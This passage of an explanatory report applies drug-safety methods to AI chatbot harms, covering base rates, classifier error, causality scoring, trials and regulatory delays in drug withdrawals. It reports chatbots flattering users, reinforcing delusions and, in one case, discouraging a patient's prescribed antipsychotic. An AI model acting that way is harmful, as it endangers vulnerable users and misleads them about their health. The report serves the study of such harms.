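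The national reporting system was better suited to finding this harm than a search of health records. The FDA required vaccine providers to report serious adverse events after COVID-19 vaccination, and patients could report them too. A network with records of 4% of the first 7.98 million doses would have captured an average of 0.6 of the 15 cases, and more likely than not would have captured none. The reporting system covered everyone, but reviewers had to sort through 13,725 reports, 97% of them not serious, according to *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. They could then calculate rates from the cases because clinics had recorded every dose.

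### How many suicides to expect among chatbot users

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative who had confided in a chatbot died by suicide. To judge whether such deaths are unusually common, a reviewer needs to know how many to expect. At roughly the American rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 1,400 suicides a year among a chatbot's 10 million users, or about 27 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A few dozen cases in the news are therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one, because nobody knows how many other cases there were.

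The expected number depends heavily on who the users are. The table applies assumed rates to three possible groups of 10 million.

| Users | Assumed suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| A cross-section of the population | 14 | 1,400 |
| Teenagers only | 7 | 700 |
| A cross-section, plus a 1% share who recently left a psychiatric hospital | 14 for most users, 500 for the 1% | About 1,890 |

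If a careful count finds 1,200 suicides, that is 200 fewer than expected for a cross-section of the population but 500 more than expected for teenagers. Prior illness can bias the comparison in the other direction. If people turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, its users will have a high suicide rate whether the chatbot helps them, harms them or has no effect.

Even a complete count would not reveal a small effect. With 1,400 expected deaths, the yearly total would typically vary by about 37 through chance. If the chatbot doubled the risk for 1% of users, and those users otherwise had an average risk, it would add 14 deaths, too few to notice in the total. Reviewers would have to look at that 1% separately, perhaps by counting deaths among people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day. The vaccine comparison was much easier because clots with low platelets hardly ever occur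 without a cause such as the vaccine.

### News reports compared with miles driven

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with mandatory records of both harm and use. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) compared these records with self-driving incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database.

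The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for slow news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases like those of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The exact percentages need checking, because the paper describes the overlap as 85 months but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

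Abraham and colleagues then divided the news incidents by miles driven. The monthly count was almost flat, but the rate appeared to fall as the cars drove more. They take this as a sign that more driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. The fall was well within the range of chance (p = 0.27), so the data also fit a constant rate.

They recommend that experts interpret the counts using their knowledge of the industry. With only news incidents and industry knowledge, they could identify when the company Cruise arrived in 2022 and withdrew in 2023. Those events changed how much driving took place, but knowing about them doesn't establish the risk per mile.

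Most AI products have no equivalent of mileage. For deepfakes, the same researchers used the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute. Bookmarks may track programmers' interest, but they don't measure how much the programs are used, because one person can make thousands of fake videos with one program.

### What developers can count in their logs

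Chatbot developers can measure exposure directly because their servers record every conversation. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Clio groups a batch of conversations by similarity and then uses Claude to label the groups. Researchers can use it to find uses they hadn't thought to look for. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations also used logs to calculate its rates.

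OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
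|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures are best read as exposure, the number of people for whom a bad answer could do serious damage, rather than as counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but outside researchers were still relying on them in mid-2026.

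### Why rare harms are hard to count with software

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous reply. A classifier, which is software that sorts conversations into categories, detects 90% of the dangerous conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
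| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. A developer that published the share of flagged conversations would report a rate of 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate.

Analysts can correct for these errors if they know how often the classifier makes them:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

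In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, which is the correct 1 in 1,000. But a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. If the specificity is really 99.05% and the analysts believe it is 99%, they will calculate a rate of 0.44 per 1,000, less than half the true one. To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations. This is why OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates.

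Reviewers could remove the false alarms by reading all the flagged conversations, which would take a reasonable amount of work, but they wouldn't find the 10 dangerous ones that the software missed. They would have to read almost 10,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find each of those.

A classifier can also perform better in tests than in real use. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed at Microsoft to detect eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging the user to replace human relationships. In the best system, an inexpensive model picks out suspicious replies and a language model judges them. On a test set, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases. But the researchers had written prompts to provoke these behaviours, which made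 them more common in the data than in ordinary conversations. Where a behaviour is rarer, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. The researchers say their results can't show how common the behaviours are among the public.

They measured behaviour instead of harm because a log may show that a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion, but not what happened to that user afterwards.

### Separating harm from exposure for chatbots and self-harm

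*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing their trends. The method starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period is covered.

Their test case asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. To estimate exposure, they applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all the main chatbots, using published data on user numbers and web traffic. To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's test results for successive models and assumed that 60% of replies were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

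| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a poor reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The paper prints the division behind the 0.55 the wrong way round, as 3 ÷ 1.7, but the result is right. Because exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, the researchers classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they simulated the uncertainty in the four estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", in which harm per conversation is rising too, 9.8%. The label is easy to misunderstand, since the estimated number of poor replies grew by 1.6 million.

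The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's data. Because the researchers used the same 0.15% for both years, the tripling in exposure reflects growth in users, not any change in how often people confide in chatbots. The shares of poor replies come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, and the company says the error rates don't represent average use. The real number of poor replies could be far below 4 million. The downward trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years.

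News databases would have given a very different impression. The researchers found 8 matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but concluded that the available data could not support any classification.

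### Searching psychiatric records in Denmark

One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), records a whole study as a single incident. In the study, researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of 53,974 patients of a Danish regional psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. The search covered more than 10 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025.

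The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and agreed on 38 patients whose chatbot use might have contributed to their symptoms. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

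Unlike news databases, the study covers a known population of patients whose doctors recorded what happened to them. But 38 out of 53,974, or 0.07%, is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, since OpenAI counted conversations by all kinds of users in a single week.

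Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use. More patients may have been harmed, more may have used chatbots, or doctors may have started asking about chatbot use after reading about the problem. A hospital could separate these explanations by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use. It would then have a count of users as well as a count of suspected harms.

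### What Reddit posts could have revealed in 2024

People also describe their experiences in public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to identify topics and track each topic's share of posts over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

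To see whether anyone could have noticed this at the time, the researchers then ran a sequential test that raises an alarm when a topic's share grows by more than 5% over its earlier level, with a 10% overall risk of a false alarm. The test could have raised an alarm about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

Hindsight helped, because the researchers already knew therapy was a topic worth watching. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have raised an alarm at about the same time, though few people would have considered that a safety problem. The result also depended on the software settings. When the test used the topics the software had identified by March 2023, it never raised an alarm about therapy.

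The denominator here is the number of posts, so a topic's share shows what people think is worth posting about. Posts about programming became less common, for example, probably because using ChatGPT to write code no longer seemed remarkable. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and better educated than the general population. A post about therapy doesn't necessarily report harm, and about 20% of the posts that concerned therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life.

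The posts did show how much some users cared. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints in three large categories involved emotional support or attachment. A separate OpenAI study had found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. An analyst who looked only at the share of messages might have judged the subject too minor to monitor.

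### Getting rates from data that developers hold

OpenAI now lets researchers download some usage data, but most harm rates can't be calculated from it. The published growth figures show changes since July 2023 instead of numbers of users, and exclude everyone under 18. Researchers therefore can't use them to check whether there were more suicides among teenage users than expected, because that requires the number of teenage users and their ages.

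The Sentinel arrangement would suit AI companies fairly well. A public office could agree on definitions with several developers and send each the same query, such as the number of users in each age group who asked about medicine doses last month, by model version. The developers would run the query on their own logs and return totals, without releasing any conversations. The office would need the right to inspect how developers produced those totals, because a developer could make its rates look better by counting automated test traffic as use.

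To learn what happened to people afterwards, the office would have to ask them. During the vaccine campaign, the CDC's v-safe programme sent volunteers text messages and short surveys about their health. An AI office could send similar surveys to a sample of chatbot users over several months. With the users' permission, researchers could also check their hospital records. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a random sample of 100,000 weekly users would include only about 70 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the office would need to invite extra people from that group. It would also need to follow up those who stopped replying, since some might be in hospital.

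## Judging whether the product caused the harm

Even an accurate rate can't show whether a chatbot makes people ill or attracts people who are already becoming ill. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, drug safety staff face the same problem. They judge whether the medicine caused the illness, first in single cases and then across a series of cases.

### How an assessor judges one drug case

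If a woman who drinks heavily goes into hospital with liver failure while taking a new blood pressure pill, an assessor first checks the timing. The pill can't have started the problem if her blood tests were abnormal before the first dose. The assessor then looks for other causes, such as alcohol, a virus or another medicine.

A patient's recovery after she stops taking a drug (dechallenge) is only modest evidence that the drug caused her illness, since many illnesses get better anyway and doctors usually start treatment at the same time. A relapse after she takes the drug again (rechallenge) is much stronger evidence, but doctors seldom restart a drug that may have nearly killed someone. Many rechallenges happen by accident, such as when a second doctor prescribes the same drug.

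*Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) lists two methods as the most widely used for judging from these facts whether a drug caused the harm. One, the WHO-UMC system from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, relies on the assessor's judgment.

| WHO-UMC category | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping and, if necessary, a relapse after restarting |
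| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, recovery after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible causes |
| Conditional | More data, which the assessor is waiting for |
| Unassessable | Information that nobody can supply |

The pill is a "possible" cause of the woman's liver failure because alcohol could also explain it. The pill would become a "probable" cause if doctors ruled out alcohol and every other likely cause, and her liver recovered after she stopped taking it.

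The other is the Naranjo scale of 1981, which replaces overall judgment with ten questions. It adds 2 points if the event followed the drug, 2 if the event returned when the drug was restarted, and 2 if there is no other possible cause. The opposite answer to any of these subtracts 1 point. Most of the other questions are worth 1 point. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

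The question about other causes often decides the result. *Acute Psychosis and Dissociative Syndrome Following Binge Recreational Nitrous Oxide Use* describes a woman who had also taken MDMA and gone without sleep. Nitrous oxide scored 4 ("possible") because both were counted as alternative causes, and it would have scored 7 ("probable") without them.

### How far assessors disagree

In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017), Mouton, Mehta and colleagues asked four experienced assessors in Cape Town to judge 48 suspected reactions. For each case, two used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions.

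The two assessors chose the same category in 34 of the 48 cases with the WHO-UMC system, but in only 22 with the flowchart. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system and 0.27 for the flowchart. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, the paper that introduced the flowchart, had reported a higher kappa of 0.43 among seven assessors.

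Fixed questions didn't produce agreement because the assessors answered them differently. They disagreed most about whether the patient's underlying disease was a likely cause. One assessor also tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used.

Assessors of reports about chatbots may also disagree about what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm to mental health that a support group had collected. Pairs of raters with clinical experience agreed perfectly on which accounts described a suicide. Kappa was 0.52 for whether the person had delusions and 0.35 for whether this was the person's first mental illness. An assessor needs to know both of these facts before judging whether the chatbot caused the harm.

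### Replaying a conversation

With a chatbot, an assessor has to explain why the system wrote a harmful reply and judge whether that reply harmed the user. Balendran and colleagues proposed investigating the reply by reproducing the error and removing parts of the system, which engineers can do but drug assessors cannot.

Suppose a chatbot told a man that strangers were sending him coded messages. Engineers load the conversation up to that reply and generate the next reply 50 times. The chatbot makes the same claim in 18 of them. The engineers then remove its stored memory of earlier chats and generate another 50 replies, and it makes the claim in only 4. The memory probably contributed, though it isn't the whole explanation.

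Chatbots produce replies partly at random, so a company that replays a complaint once and gets a sensible answer has learned very little. By the rule of three, engineers need about 60 replays to be reasonably sure of seeing a dangerous reply that has a 5% chance of appearing each time.

The replay also needs to include everything that shaped the original reply. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He gave his doctors a transcript in which ChatGPT praised his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic they had prescribed. He didn't ask for such a supportive tone in that transcript, but he might have in another chat that the doctors didn't have.

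The man later put the same prompt into a different language model, and it suggested he see a doctor. A safer reply was therefore possible, but this comparison doesn't explain why ChatGPT replied differently, since more than one thing may have changed. To test that properly, engineers would need the original model version, its instructions and the stored memory. Nobody can run the test if the company has deleted the model, so companies should keep a working copy of any version with an open case.

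Engineers can test single replies but not six weeks of conversation, because once a new reply replaces the old one, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studies how delusional language develops over many turns by using simulated users built from the posting histories of people on Reddit, although a simulated user can't become ill.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also notes that even a reply that clearly encourages a delusion doesn't prove that the user's belief grew stronger than it would have after a different reply. Contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, often doesn't weaken it.

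### Scoring a composite case

This invented case combines features of published ones. A 27-year-old man with no history of psychosis starts using a chatbot for work. In the third week he asks it about patterns in old radio broadcasts, and it calls his ideas a breakthrough. In the fourth week his doctor prescribes a stimulant for attention problems. By the sixth week he is talking to the chatbot for five hours a night and sleeping for four, and he is convinced that it is conscious and has chosen him to deliver a message.

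His sister takes him to hospital in the seventh week. Doctors stop the stimulant, start an antipsychotic and help him sleep, and he has no access to the chatbot. The delusions fade within ten days.

| Naranjo question, adapted | Yes / no | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 / 0 | Case reports, but none conclusive | 0 |
| Did the delusions begin after he started using it? | +2 / −1 | His texts to his sister are ordinary until week three | +2 |
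| Did they fade after he stopped? | +1 / 0 | Yes, though treatment began at the same time | +1 |
| Did they return when he restarted? | +2 / −1 | He has not restarted | 0 |
| Could something else have caused them? | −1 / +2 | Stimulant, lack of sleep, a first psychotic illness | −1 |
| Did they return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Nobody tried one | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in his blood? | +1 / 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
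| Were they worse with heavier use? | +1 / 0 | Both grew together, so the order is unclear | 0 |
| Had a similar product affected him before? | +1 / 0 | No earlier use | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | Psychiatric examination and dated chat log | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **3: possible** |

A relapse after he went back to the chatbot, with nothing else changed, would add 2 points and make the case "probable". No doctor could ethically arrange that, and when people go back without a doctor arranging it, other things have usually changed too. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered in hospital, where doctors gave her antipsychotics and paused her stimulant.

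Her delusions returned three months later. By then she was using ChatGPT again, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. The chatbot had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and its replies did little to reinforce her new delusions. Pierre and colleagues think this relapse supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. However, they concluded from the logs before her first admission that the chatbot had helped her first delusions to form.

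Ruling out other causes would also change the man's score. Suppose pharmacy records show that he never collected the stimulant, and his watch shows that he slept normally until after the delusions began. The answer to the question about other causes would still probably be "unknown", because psychotic illnesses often begin in the twenties. That answer gives a total of 4 and leaves the case at "possible". Several years without a relapse would make a firmer answer reasonable, and a firm "no" would raise the total to 6.

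The Naranjo scale also misses some useful evidence. If the delusions had faded after he gave up only the chatbot, while he was still taking the stimulant and before any treatment, the case would still get only one point for recovery, but an assessor using the WHO-UMC system could reasonably upgrade it to "probable". No Naranjo question covers the replay either, so an AI version should score the fault in the reply separately from its effect on the user.

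If old texts showed that he believed in the radio messages before he used the chatbot, the total would fall to 0, or "doubtful". The chatbot could still have made him worse, which the assessor should score as a separate event. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 patients at one American medical centre whose notes linked chatbot use to worse psychosis. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and started symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people.

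### Judging a series of cases

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal: its strength, consistency across studies, specificity, timing, whether more exposure brings more harm, its plausibility, its fit with other knowledge, evidence from experiments, and analogies with known causes. He didn't intend them as a checklist, but the timing has to be right, because a cause must come before its effect.

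The evidence that chatbots cause delusions is uneven. Doctors in several countries have described similar cases, and flattery by chatbots is a plausible mechanism. *Folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions, provides an analogy. But nobody knows how strong the association is, because measuring it would require knowing how often delusions occur in comparable people who don't use chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply a cause.

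A particular problem is confounding by indication, where people's reason for using a product is itself linked to the harm. For example, people on antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who take none, largely because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with depression.

People in distress have good reasons to seek out a chatbot. It is available at any hour and doesn't tire of the subject, and they may be too ashamed to tell a friend. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of psychosis often search online for explanations of their strange experiences, and a chatbot can replace the search engine.

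Heavy use can therefore be a symptom. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The same problem affects Bergson's study, where 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Chatbots may be especially dangerous early in an illness, or people who don't yet know they are ill may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

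A self-controlled design partly solves this problem by comparing each person with themselves at other times. Suppose 90 patients each had one relapse during a 50-week period, and each used a chatbot heavily for 10 of those weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 18 relapses would fall in the heavy weeks. If 30 do, relapses are twice as common during heavy use, at 3 a week compared with 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 a week at other times.

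Family history, sex and long-standing illness can't explain that ratio, because they are the same in both periods, but lack of sleep or a new stimulant still could. With enough patients like the man in the composite case, researchers could calculate the ratio separately for weeks with and without the stimulant. They should also look at the weeks just before heavy use began. If symptoms were already rising then, the illness was probably causing the heavy use.

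A version change makes a better comparison because it affects users on the same day regardless of how they feel. Researchers could follow the same people's symptoms before and after the change. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected, most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025, around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But that update lasted only days, more people were using chatbots by then, and the support group didn't start collecting accounts until August. The timing is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't evidence against any one version.

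### Randomized trials of chatbot use

Random assignment removes confounding by indication. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

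The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a length of time, so lonelier people may simply have talked more.

The randomized comparisons showed small effects. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. Randomization doesn't fully protect this comparison from bias, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Loneliness fell overall during the four weeks, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

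*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes larger trials, with 3,534 people, that randomized the chatbot's personality. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

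The warmer versions of the chatbot increased people's sadness at ending conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones. They were also 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. People became more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm by the same measure. This is the best causal evidence so far that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it.

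Two other trials compared using a chatbot with not using one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), using a companion chatbot for three weeks had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with playing word games. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among people with access to Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, than among those without it. The effect evidently depends on which chatbot people use and what they use it for.

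These trials can't settle whether chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a group of 3,534 would include only two or three such people. The sessions were also far shorter than the hours a night that some patients describe. Assigning vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could randomly offer some heavy users a less agreeable version or a limit on session length, and count relapses.

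### Deaths and the lawsuits

After a suicide, an assessor can't learn anything from stopping or restarting the product. Even for drugs, Mouton's assessors were unsure how to follow the Liverpool flowchart when the patient had died. The chat log and the person's medical history may be the only evidence, and much of the argument will be about what would have happened without the chatbot.

Families have brought wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, and in October 2026 eight American states filed their own suits against OpenAI over alleged harms to users, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Moen (2026) found in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that, as of 25 October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot service, has settled cases against it, but a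 settlement doesn't establish what caused the harm.

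## Deciding who reviews the evidence and who can act on it

When reviewers conclude that a product is hurting people, somebody still has to change its label, restrict its use or take it off the market. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) for four and a half years after a large trial suggested that it raised the risk of heart attacks, and both Merck and the FDA had the trial's results for most of that time.

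### How rofecoxib stayed on sale

Merck developed rofecoxib to relieve pain while causing fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as naproxen. Its VIGOR trial compared the two drugs in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Over a median of nine months, ulcers, bleeding and similar problems were less than half as common on rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5. These harms were the trial's main endpoint, but heart attacks turned out to matter more. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

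Bombardier and colleagues left out three of the 20 heart attacks when they published the trial in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Merck had stopped counting cardiovascular events a month before it stopped counting stomach events, and the three came after the earlier date. In 2005 the journal's editors wrote in an expression of concern that at least two of the authors had known about the missing cases months before publication. The academic authors replied that the analysis had followed a cut-off fixed in advance and that three more events did not change their conclusions.

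The omission lowered the ratio of heart attacks only from 5 to 4.25. But all three missing patients had no established need for aspirin, and the article reported no significant difference among patients in that group.

Merck suggested that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart, as low-dose aspirin does. This was plausible because both drugs make blood clot less easily, but VIGOR could not test it without a placebo group. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain a ratio of 5, but aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the randomized trials finished by the end of 2000 and estimated that rofecoxib multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 2.3. They argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier, but Merck disputed their analysis.

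The FDA had the full count by October 2000 and discussed it with outside advisers in February 2001. That September it reprimanded Merck for playing down the heart attacks in its marketing. The label did not mention the finding until April 2002, and then only under "precautions", a less prominent heading than "warnings". The FDA could not dictate the wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled the matter, although Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib stopped bowel polyps from coming back. The trial compared the drug with a placebo, so a benefit from naproxen could not explain the difference.

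| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 | 2,586 |
| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Cardiovascular result | 20 heart attacks against 4 | 46 patients with a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event against 26 |
| Results reached Merck | March 2000 | September 2004 |

Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. It said that the extra risk had appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have reassured anyone who had taken the drug briefly. In 2006 the journal corrected a statistical error in the article on APPROVe and removed the claim about 18 months.

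Nobody counted the people rofecoxib harmed, so the totals are estimates. David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, first calculated that the drug had caused about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States from 1999 to 2003. In *The Lancet* in 2005, he and his colleagues put the figure at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. The second estimate is higher partly because it was based on the risk ratios from the trials, which were larger than the ratio in the insurance records Graham had studied. Both estimates come from multiplying a small extra risk by millions of users, so modest changes in the assumed risk change the total by tens of thousands.

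Merck could have stopped selling rofecoxib at any time, but the drug brought in about $2.5 billion a year. Inside the FDA, the safety office where Graham worked could analyse the evidence, but the office that had approved the drug decided whether to act on it. Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. FDA managers described their comments as ordinary scientific review.

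### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex, under the name Mediator, from 1976. It was approved for people with diabetes or high blood fats, but doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. The body converts part of it into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from two diet drugs. Those drugs came off the market worldwide in 1997 because they damaged heart valves.

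A cardiologist in Marseille reported a damaged heart valve in a patient taking benfluorex in 1999, and the drug went off the market in Spain and Italy a few years later. It stayed on the market in France until November 2009. By then, Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, had compared 27 patients who had unexplained valve disease with 54 similar patients who did not. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, compared with three of the 54.

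About five million French people had used benfluorex. Estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 500 to 2,000, with a figure of 1,300 in one widely cited study. In 2011 government inspectors concluded that the French medicines agency could and should have withdrawn the drug in 1999. They said the agency had become used to cooperating with the companies it regulated. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the manufacturer, Servier, of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the agency for acting too slowly.

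The rofecoxib dispute was at least about how to interpret an ambiguous trial. For benfluorex, the chemistry, the earlier withdrawals and the first case reports all suggested harm, and the agency had the power to suspend the drug, so more data would probably have made little difference.

### How long withdrawals take

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals from 1953 to 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the products took 15 years or more. The delay did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country.

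The same researchers had earlier examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of deaths. For 47% of these, more than two years passed between the first report of a death and the withdrawal.

These figures overstate the avoidable delay, because one report is seldom enough to justify a withdrawal. But they also leave out dangerous drugs that are still on sale. This omission matters most for recent drugs, since a drug that went on sale in 2005 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within eight years. Recent delays should therefore look shorter than old ones even if nothing had improved, which makes the lack of a clear improvement more worrying.

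### What the United States and Europe changed

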